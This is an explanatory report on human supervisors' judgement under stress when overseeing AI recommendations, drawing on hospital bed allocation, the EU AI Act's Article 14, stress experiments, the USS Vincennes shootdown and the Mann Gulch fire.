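# Human judgement under stress when supervising AI decisions in complex organisations

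## What a person with final authority over AI decisions has to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change what it does or what follows from it. Hospitals, power-grid control rooms, trading firms and military staffs use this arrangement in some of their work. The AI system ranks, predicts, warns or proposes an action, and a named person keeps final authority, which is the formal power to approve, change, stop or refuse the decision. This report calls that person the supervisor, whatever their job title. A recommendation is any output that the system offers as a basis for a decision, such as a risk score, a ranked list or a request to approve an action. An override is any decision in which the supervisor departs from a recommendation.

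### A bed manager during a surge

Kettering General Hospital in England tried out such an arrangement for deciding which patient goes into which bed. *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital*, a 2023 case study from the Accelerated Capability Environment, the Home Office programme that ran the project, describes a proof of concept that predicts demand from past admissions, ranks the possible beds and explains the ranking. A human scheduler makes the final allocation. The scheduler has to know which beds are free, which have oxygen, which patients need isolating and when the present occupants will leave. Senior managers called these staff "super humans". One of them, quoted in NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI*, described the difficult moments, when ambulances cannot unload or the empty beds are in the wrong place.

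*GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes a commercial system that forecasts hospital capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a tool like Kettering's. At 18:00 the board shows six empty beds, eleven patients in the emergency department need a bed, and ambulances are queuing outside. The tool recommends sending a man with pneumonia to a bed with piped oxygen, and the bed manager has to approve or refuse.

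She needs to know what is going on, because the remedy depends on the cause. Eleven waiting patients could mean that unusually many have arrived, or that arrivals are normal but the ward round is late and nobody has gone home yet.

She also has to judge whether the recommended bed suits this man. Ten minutes ago a nurse phoned to report suspected influenza in the next bed, and nobody has entered that in the system.

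Then she has to predict the effects of her decision. The board shows six empty beds, but four of them are for patients whose transfers she approved in the past hour and who are still in the emergency department waiting for porters. That leaves two beds for the seven patients who have no bed assigned. If the man takes the last bed with oxygen, the next patient who needs oxygen will wait.

The person with final authority also has to check whether she is approving a recommendation for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. For example, a hospital bed manager may be inclined to approve the AI's choice of bed because she has accepted its last twenty recommendations, ambulance crews are waiting, and approving is the quickest way to clear the screen.

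A tool's design determines how much of this work the person still has to do. The Kettering developers compared a "greedy" method, which picks the best bed for each patient at admission, with Monte Carlo tree search, which also accounts for patients likely to arrive in the next couple of hours. They put the greedy method into the user interface because it needed less computing power and could show the reasons for its suggestions. The screen also showed forecast demand, but the person had to weigh that forecast against the suggested bed.

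### Approving, watching and reviewing

The bed manager must approve each action before it happens. Lawyers and engineers call this a human "in the loop". Other supervisors watch an automated process and can stop it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, calls this "on the loop". It also describes a human "in command", who decides whether to use the system at all but need not follow its individual decisions. A supervisor may also review decisions after they have taken effect, case by case or in samples.

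In practice, the most important feature of an oversight arrangement is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the system needs her approval, its actions wait, so decisions are delayed when she is overloaded. If she only monitors the system, its actions go ahead unless she intervenes, and when overloaded she ends up watching without intervening. Reviewing decisions afterwards gives her more time, but some harm can no longer be undone by then. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of people whom the police arrest on the basis of a system's output and release once a human has reviewed the case.

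Formal authority can also give a misleading picture of how decisions are made. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS paper, they frequently followed the algorithm in practice. This does not prove that they had stopped thinking, since the algorithm may often have been right. To tell the difference, an organisation needs to know the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a supervisor catches. It can measure this by slipping known wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, into the ordinary work.

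### Terms for the mental work

Sense-making is working out what is going on when the signs are ambiguous. A person builds an account that explains the signs and revises it as more come in. The account she is using at any moment is called the frame. It explains the data she has and also influences what she looks at next. For example, a bed manager who thinks the ward round is late will check the discharge list, and may not ask the ambulance service how many more patients are coming. Karl Weick, who brought sense-making into the study of organisations in the late 1960s, held that people prefer a plausible account to an accurate one.

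Situation awareness is a person's picture of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The most widely used model of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with pilots and plant operators. At the first level, perception, a plant operator reads the temperatures on the panel. At the second, comprehension, the operator combines the readings into a view of what is happening in the plant. At the third, projection, the operator extends that view into the near future. Each level depends on those below it, so a bed manager who mistakes six empty beds for six available ones will make a wrong projection however well she reasons. A supervisor's projection also has to include the effects of past decisions that have not yet appeared, such as the arrival of four patients who are still waiting for porters.

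A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency for judgement to depart from what the evidence supports. The errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out over many decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses an older definition, in which people treat the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead a supervisor to follow wrong advice, as radiologists did in a 2023 experiment with mammograms, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. After one bad recommendation, a supervisor may well swing from overreliance to underreliance.

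Acute stress is a short, strong bodily and mental response to a demand that feels greater than one's means of meeting it. Time pressure is having less time than the task needs. People often confuse the two because surges bring both, but either can occur without the other. For example, an experienced bed manager may feel calm with too little time to check a transfer properly, while a new one may feel sick with stress over whether to close the hospital to ambulances, even with the whole night to decide.

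### What makes an organisation complex

Here, a complex organisation is one in which the parts depend on one another, effects are delayed, and information passes through many people before it reaches the person who decides. A large organisation without these features is not complex in this sense.

*Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, a review of research on the rooms from which hospitals manage patient flow, describes how transport, admission, bed assignment and housekeeping staff rely on one another's information. A bed becomes usable only after a doctor has discharged the patient, the patient has left, a cleaner has finished and somebody has recorded all this. If the recording lags by forty minutes, the board shows the ward as it was forty minutes ago. At Kettering, the developers found no centralised information on patient flow.

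So the supervisor rarely sees the situation itself. She relies on reports, and the AI system works from much the same ones. If an out-of-date entry causes the system to make an error, it has probably misled her too, so her agreement with the system adds little assurance. Her best chance of catching such an error is information that reached her another way, like the nurse's phone call.

### Bainbridge's ironies

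Psychologists noticed long before current AI that automating a job could make the part left to people harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of this problem, deals mainly with process plants and draws some examples from aircraft cockpits.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including the abnormal cases. The operator then spends ordinary days watching, and their skills fade without use. Their knowledge fades too, because people readily retrieve only what they use often. When the operator does have to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice than before.

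Taking over also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time, so they act on minimal information.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy figures without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to confirm that a computer has decided well when the organisation installed it because it decides better or faster than a person.

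That claim is too strong for the bed manager. She cannot recompute a ranking of hundreds of beds, but suspected influenza is reason enough to refuse without doing so. Bainbridge herself allowed that a person might still judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. The half-hour limit also fits someone watching a quiet screen better than someone approving transfers in a surge, when far too much is happening.

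The argument about practice applies more fully. Someone who has spent two years approving ranked lists may have had very little practice at placing patients without one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also thought that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The Kettering team made a similar trade-off when it chose the method whose decisions could be explained over the one that looked ahead.

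She also warns in her paper against seeding errors. Artificially raising the rate of computer failures could keep operators alert, but they would then stop trusting the computer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge explains why oversight is hard. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take its main aim to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

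A person with final authority over AI decisions needs causal power, meaning that some action open to her would make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option". *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the AI scheduling system. She finds no one and works the shift she had asked not to work. Sometimes the option exists but the organisation blocks it. In Poland, job-centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but according to the EDPS paper, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

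The person with final authority needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, the system and the likely effects of stepping in. She also needs self-control, which means being able to decide what to do, carry it out and keep her attention on the task. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, she does not meet this condition, and the job is at fault. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees could in theory have understood and overridden the output, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

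All the conditions must be met, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Each comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, which depends on the setting. They also hold that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so a nurse who cannot override the roster is not responsible for it, even if her name is on the form. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash that fits this reasoning. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how people felt, and does not settle whether they would also have caught fewer errors.

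Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each condition. Three of the hindrances matter most for a supervisor under strain:

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | undermines | undermines | | |
| Exhaustion | | undermines | undermines | undermines |
| Automation bias | | undermines | undermines | undermines |

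Time pressure takes away the chance to gather information and, in extreme cases, the chance to act, as when a person has only a split second to override the AI. On this account, it does not by itself remove self-control, so a worker who slams the stop button by reflex still counts as having decided. Exhaustion instead impairs the person, who may be too tired to use the facts even when they are all on the screen.

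The mapping by Sterz and colleagues has no row for acute stress, and exhaustion is a poor substitute because it builds up over a shift or a month, while acute stress can arrive in seconds. Judging by the definitions, acute stress would probably threaten self-control and epistemic access first, because both depend on attention. Intentions seem safer, though a supervisor who badly wants the queue to move may start to care more about the queue than the risk. All of this is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues write that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research.

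### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar list into law for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
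- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border uses. Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

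Most of what Article 14 requires corresponds to power, knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues observe that it contains little that directly corresponds to intentions. They also find the clause on automation bias out of place, because it singles out one psychological hazard among many. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that clause. The clause requires only awareness, and a bed manager can be well aware of automation bias and still approve the twenty-first transfer without looking. Article 14 does not mention stress or time pressure.

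The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

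## How stress changes judgement and reliance on AI

Most of the evidence on how acute stress affects judgement comes from work that involved no AI. Psychologists have put volunteers under stress in laboratories, researchers have watched emergency workers handle simulated patients, and investigators have reconstructed accidents. A few recent experiments include AI advice, though some impose a time limit instead of inducing stress.

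### From a demand to a decision

Stress affects people differently, depending partly on whether they think they can meet the demand. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 25 emergency medical workers in the United States, describes two responses. People who judge their resources sufficient treat the demand as a challenge, which can sharpen their attention and movements. Those who judge their resources insufficient treat it as a threat, and their working memory, recall and organisation of the task tend to get worse. The same surge of patients could therefore improve one bed manager's performance and impair another's.

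Doroc, Yadav and Murawski explain in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025) that the body responds to stress at two speeds. Within seconds, the fight-or-flight response, driven by adrenaline, makes the heart beat faster and the skin sweat. This response fades within minutes of the stressor ending. A slower system releases the hormone cortisol, which frees stored energy and holds back functions such as digestion. Cortisol rises within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressor ends.

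Suppose the bed manager takes a call about a coach crash at 18:00, and the worst is over by 18:05. Her heart rate has probably fallen by 18:15, but her cortisol may stay high until some time between 18:45 and 19:05. She makes many of the evening's decisions during that time, when she may feel quite calm.

Doroc and colleagues describe a growing consensus that acute stress impairs flexible thinking, planning and working memory, which is the ability to hold a few facts in mind while using them. The bed manager needs working memory to remember that four of the six empty beds are promised, so only two are usable. If she forgets this, she has only the board's figure of six to go on.

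Stress also narrows attention. According to Hou and colleagues, ambulance crew members under stress miss radio messages, or concentrate on a procedure and fail to notice that the patient is deteriorating. People who are less able to work things out fall back on what they have practised, which the interviewed workers described as "falling to the level of training". This can easily lead to early closure. Comparing two explanations for a crowded emergency department takes memory and attention, so a person short of both may settle on the first explanation that fits and stop looking.

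None of the experiments below covers this whole sequence, and it does not always happen. Doroc and colleagues also cite studies in which stressed people performed as well as or better than unstressed people.

Stress impairs well-rehearsed routines least. In a simulated cardiac emergency that Hou and colleagues summarise, paramedics under high stress still carried out the practised actions on a checklist, but their communication, overall performance and later recall of the case declined. The effects may differ in other jobs. *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers*, a review of four simulation studies that included police officers and child protection workers, reports that results varied with how acute the stress was and the type of task.

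Stress probably interferes more with overriding an AI system's recommendations than with approving them. A supervisor may have approved thousands of recommendations, so approving them is routine. To refuse one, she has to revise a plan and explain the change to colleagues, and people do both less well under stress.

### Stress on problems with a right answer

To test whether stress makes decisions worse, Doroc and colleagues used problems with a right answer. Many other stress experiments ask people to choose between gambles, where a cautious choice is no more correct than a bold one. The 42 participants, mostly university students, each attended two sessions, on average four days apart.

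In one session, participants took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing stress. They spent five minutes each on preparing a pitch for their dream job, delivering it in front of two supposed experts, and counting down from 2047 in steps of 17. In the other session, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in fifteens, with nobody watching. Half of the participants did the stressful session first.

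After each session, participants attempted 72 "knapsack" problems. For each one, the screen showed eight items, each with a weight and a value, and the participant had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. In one example, the limit is 80 kg and the target is $158. The items weighing 7, 8, 9, 21 and 30 kg total 75 kg and are worth $165, so the answer is yes. Participants earned 70 Australian cents for each correct answer.

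Doroc and colleagues set the difficulty with a formula:

difficulty index = |target − best attainable value| ÷ total value of all the items

A small index means a hard problem. The eight items in the example are worth $224 in total, and the best attainable value is $165, which is $7 away from the target. The index is therefore 7 ÷ 224, or about 0.03, which counts as hard. With a target of $142, the index would be about 0.10, which counts as easy because the target is well below the best attainable value.

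The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose in the stressful session. Across both sessions, they got 79.5% of the problems right. A cortisol response one standard deviation larger was associated with a 1.7 percentage point drop in accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1), or roughly one extra mistake in 72 problems.

The effect was larger on the 36% of problems where participants used the full 40 seconds. On those, the same difference in cortisol went with a drop of 4.5 points. On the rest, the drop was 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. The worst results came in the stressful session, on problems that had a solution. Participants got 82% of these right when they finished in time and 57% when they did not, while random guessing would have got 50%. Stressed people who ran out of time answered "no" more often, which made them more accurate when no solution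 existed and less accurate when one did.

Doroc and colleagues expected stress to do more harm on hard problems than on easy ones. Among the 27, it did about the same harm on both. In the full sample, the harm was concentrated on hard problems, but only under one of the three stress measures. These results only weakly support the common belief that stress mainly harms complex decisions.

The eye-tracking results also complicate the idea that stress narrows attention. When stress and a time-out coincided, people looked at more items and spent less time on each. Perhaps a stressed person can skim everything on one screen and still miss what happens elsewhere in the room, but this experiment could not test that.

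The time-out result needs the most caution. Doroc and colleagues found it while exploring their data and had not registered their analysis in advance. They also did not control who ran out of time. Participants who were already confused would be more likely to use all 40 seconds and to answer wrongly, so running out of time may not have caused the errors.

### Experiments that found no harm

Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Cortisol meets GARP*, tested whether stress makes people's economic choices inconsistent. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, forbids certain contradictions between choices. For example, someone who picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another should not later pick the other when the first costs less than she is spending.

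In one experiment, 56 people held a hand in ice-cold water for up to 90 seconds, while 44 others used warm water. Twenty minutes later, everyone made fifty decisions about how to split money between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of paying out. The cold water raised cortisol but did not make the choices less consistent. In a second experiment, people started deciding straight after the cold water and were, if anything, slightly more consistent than the comparison group.

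Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, put 194 people through a group version of the Trier test or a calm alternative, and then offered them a series of coin-toss gambles. The gamble on the left stayed the same down the list while the one on the right kept improving. A person who had moved to the right had no good reason to move back, so Parslow and Rose counted each move back as an error. Without this count, carelessness can be mistaken for caution, because a person who sometimes clicks the wrong gamble will accidentally pick the safer gamble more often than a careful person with the same taste for risk.

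In Parslow and Rose's study, stress did not change attitudes to risk in the sample as a whole, and a further analysis provided substantial evidence that there was no effect. Of the 16 earlier studies they list, five also found no effect. The others found more risk-taking, less risk-taking, or mixed results that depended on the group, the kind of gamble or the timing. Only two of the 16 dealt with errors.

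Differences between the tasks may explain why Doroc and colleagues found harm and Parslow and Rose did not. A knapsack problem requires a person to combine eight weights and eight values in her head within 40 seconds, whereas a choice between two coin tosses requires only a preference. People in the ice-water experiment took about 49 seconds per choice, longer than the knapsack problems allowed. The kind of stress cannot explain the difference in results, since both studies used a version of the same stress test. Timing does not explain it well either, because Cettolin and colleagues tried both a delay and no delay.

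Parslow and Rose had enough participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed one as small as one extra mistake in 72, so the results are compatible. Stress may barely change a supervisor's willingness to take risks but still make it harder for her to tell which option is risky, especially when she runs out of time.

### When the decision comes with AI advice

A time limit made pathology experts rely more on an AI but did not make them more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate displayed. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second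 countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by dividing how far a person moved from her first estimate by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap between her final estimate and the AI's. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

They also counted the cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. "Right" meant being on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each time. But in those cases the final estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases.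 The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not give the detection rate.

The AI still helped on average under the countdown, when the experts' mean error was 15.3 points working alone and 12.2 points with the AI. A laboratory that switched the tool off during busy periods would probably have made its estimates worse.

A time limit did more harm when people had little skill at the task. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. People get about 55% of these right without help. Haduong and Smith chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their mind. A correct answer earned 50 cents. In one condition a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in another the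 worker had to finish within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

Accuracy fell under the time limit. Workers took about 20 seconds per review, against 30 seconds without a limit, so they rushed even though their usual pace would just about have fitted within it. One wrote that they "just went with" the AI's decision on the timed reviews. Workers facing a fine, by contrast, spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. In some versions they were also a little worse at sticking to a right answer when the AI was wrong, but in the statistical models pressure did not reliably predict how people used the advice. The fine was also only 80 cents, so these results are weak evidence of how people behave when a patient's life is at risk.

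Experiments that induced stress directly give less clear results. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, used the Trier test to induce stress, then had people learn a pattern with help from two AI partners, one usually right and one often wrong. Stress and a cash incentive both changed how people relied on the reliable partner, and the incentive had the larger effect. Neither had much effect on how people treated the unreliable one. People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and stressed people with a cash incentive were the slowest.

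In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, 36 people made everyday decisions with an AI adviser at three levels of stress. Those under high stress trusted the adviser less than those under low stress, but their decisions did not differ significantly. In interviews, participants said they kept to their own choice when it affected only them, but tended to take the AI's advice when they were stressed and deciding for others. Each level had only about a dozen people, so the findings need further research, but they suggest that a supervisor's stated trust in an AI may be a poor guide to what she will approve.

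Older studies of time limits also found conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. The difference may come from how hard the advice is to check. A pathologist cannot count the cells in ten seconds, and a hotel review contains almost nothing to check the AI's answer against, so a person in a hurry has little basis for questioning the AI in either case. A time limit should matter less when people can check the answer at a glance.

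Difficulty of checking could explain the results from the two tasks, but both tasks are hard to check, so they do not test that explanation. McGuire and Bernkopf's result suggests it is not the whole explanation. Their participants did the same pattern task with both partners, but stress mainly changed how much they relied on one of them, so the partner's track record must have mattered as well.

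Alternatively, people in a hurry may choose whatever takes the least effort. They would then accept advice that appears on the screen with an "approve" button, but ignore advice they have to open and read when they already have a first impression of their own. Stressed people who ran out of time on the knapsack problems behaved similarly, since "no" is the natural answer for someone who has not found a solution. If this explanation is right, time pressure could either increase or reduce reliance on AI, but none of these experiments varied the effort of accepting and refusing. A hospital could test it by requiring the bed manager to choose a reason when she approves a bed as well as when she refuses one, and checking whether her approvals during surges change.

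### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes of the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed each aircraft's speed and altitude but left people to decide what the aircraft was. Aegis made no recommendation that could have misled the crew, and its data were correct, but the crew acted on something other than those data.

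The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and the crew had received intelligence warnings of trouble around the Fourth of July. When the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim another that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

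| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's system (feet) | What the crew reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator picks up a military signal and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand in reply |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | One operator remembers a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles |
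| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | One operator remembers 7,700 feet |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Missiles leave the ship; one operator remembers 7,800 feet |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits; the ship later reports 7,800 feet and descending |

As the aircraft climbed, the ship's own radio warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. In the room where those warnings were sent, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information was reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the readout on his own console. He said afterwards that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

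A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested an explanation they called "scenario fulfillment". Once a person is sure that an aircraft is an attacking F-14, the mind may reject data that do not fit this frame, or misperceive them so that they do. Their account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, because they arrived after the hearings had closed and nobody had measured anyone's stress on the day.

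*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), gives a more mundane explanation. The system first labelled the airliner 4474, then relabelled it 4131 and gave 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. The captain asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The inquiry's timeline partly supports this explanation. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected an aircraft labelled 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. The altitude fits less well, because the jet was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it. A mix-up over labels could have started the error, and stress could have kept anyone from catching it.

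Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still attack and this one had not answered any warnings. Crowe is right that the altitude could not prove the aircraft harmless, but the captain had already held fire at 20 miles because he had detected none of the radar signals an attacking F-14 might give off. He was still weighing the evidence, so a false report at that point could have led him to fire.

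Communication between ships also failed. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing and judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, the captain assumed that the Vincennes had better information than he did and kept his assessment to himself. The error persisted after the emergency, when Crowe said in his first public account that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. In August the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with the inquiry's findings.

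### Noticing stress and responding to it

A colleague or manager can watch for behaviour like that in the cases above. The responses in this table are suggestions based on those cases, and the experiments did not test them.

| What a colleague may notice | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone repeats the same report, more loudly each time | Ask them to read the current figure off the screen and say which aircraft, patient or order it belongs to |
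| Someone misses calls or messages | Give them the message in person and take one task away from them |
| Someone decides much faster than the deadline requires | Tell them how much time is left and ask for one more check |
| Someone gives the same answer to every case | Ask what they would need to see to answer differently |
| Everyone repeats an explanation and nobody has looked at the data | Name one person to look |

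Someone may be shouting only because the room is noisy, and a fast answer may come from an expert who is right. A colleague should therefore start with something that takes a few seconds, such as a factual question. If the person answers wrongly or not at all, the colleague can take over part of the work. If the decision can safely wait, they can agree a time to come back to it. If it cannot, someone else should check the fact most likely to change it. Crowe similarly recommended after the shootdown that senior air-defence staff should confirm any important report that changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire. People will need to practise these steps until the steps are routine, for example through stress exposure training, because they can still follow routines under stress.

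Asking people how stressed they feel is a poor way to gauge their physical stress response. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, participants rated their stress after every ninth problem, and the correlation between these ratings and their cortisol response was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By 45 minutes after the stress test began, participants no longer reported significantly more negative feelings than in the calm session, but their cortisol was still higher at 65 minutes.

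Cortisol had no significant correlation with sweating or pupil size either, so these measures seem to pick up different things. This does not make cortisol the true measure of stress and self-report a poor substitute. If a bed manager says she is overloaded, her colleagues have good reason to lighten her work, but they learn much less if she says she is fine, partly because people tend to notice biases in others more readily than in themselves (the bias blind spot). Asking her how many of the six empty beds she has already promised would be more informative. If the correct answer is four and she gives a different one, someone should go through the list with her before she approves another transfer.

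## Forming one's own account of the situation

To judge a recommendation, a supervisor needs an account of the situation that does not come from the recommendation. Karl Weick's theory of how people build such accounts is mainly about groups, while Gary Klein's is mainly about how one person uses the facts in front of her. The two theories therefore lead to different advice for someone whose account no longer explains what is happening.

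### Weick and the Mann Gulch fire

In Weick's theory, people make sense of events together and largely in hindsight. They act, look back at what happened, and settle on a story plausible enough to carry on with. *Making Sense in the Fire*, a leadership webinar from Louisiana Civil Service, lists seven properties of sense-making in the theory. One is that it is "enactive", meaning that people's own actions help create the situation they then have to understand.

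In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) used sensemaking theory to explain how 13 men died in a forest fire in Montana on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch that afternoon and joined a ranger who was already there. Their radio smashed on landing. The smokejumpers and the spotters on their aircraft expected a "10:00 fire", one that the crew could surround by ten the next morning.

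The flames soon looked worse than that. But one man was taking photographs, and the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat supper with the ranger, so crew members concluded that the fire could not be very serious. They were treating other people's calm as evidence, though those people may have had no better reason to be calm than they did.

At about 5:40 Dodge rejoined the crew, who were walking towards the river. He saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead of them. He turned them round and led them uphill through tall grass, but the flames were soon advancing at 610 feet a minute, or about 11 kilometres an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. He lit a second fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, since the main fire would find no fuel there. Nobody obeyed. He survived in the ashes, and two men who had stuck together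 escaped through a crevice in the ridge.

Weick argues that the crew lost their understanding of the fire and their structure as a group at the same time. While Dodge ate, his deputy led the line, so nobody was at the back repeating orders and checking that people had understood them. The order to drop their tools then removed part of their identity as firefighters, and when Dodge lit his escape fire they thought he had gone mad. Weick argues more broadly that an organisation can be good at making decisions and still fail if its people do not know what is happening, because they cannot tell what needs deciding.

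The evidence about what the dead men thought is thin. Weick worked from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean began collecting documents in 1976, long after Dodge's death, and the two remaining survivors remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than the minutes after. An official had also persuaded them to change their testimony about the timing. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post, asks whether Weick's empirical analyses are right, given how much theory and management advice depends on them. Weick's paper is still influential. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) used it as the starting point for studying an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013.

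### Klein's data and frames

Gary Klein introduced data-frame theory in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. Its main claim, according to *Data-Frame Theory* on Klein's website, is that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. According to *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), one or two striking facts act as anchors and bring a frame to mind, and the person then dismisses whatever seems irrelevant to it as noise. When something surprises her, she can do several things with the frame.

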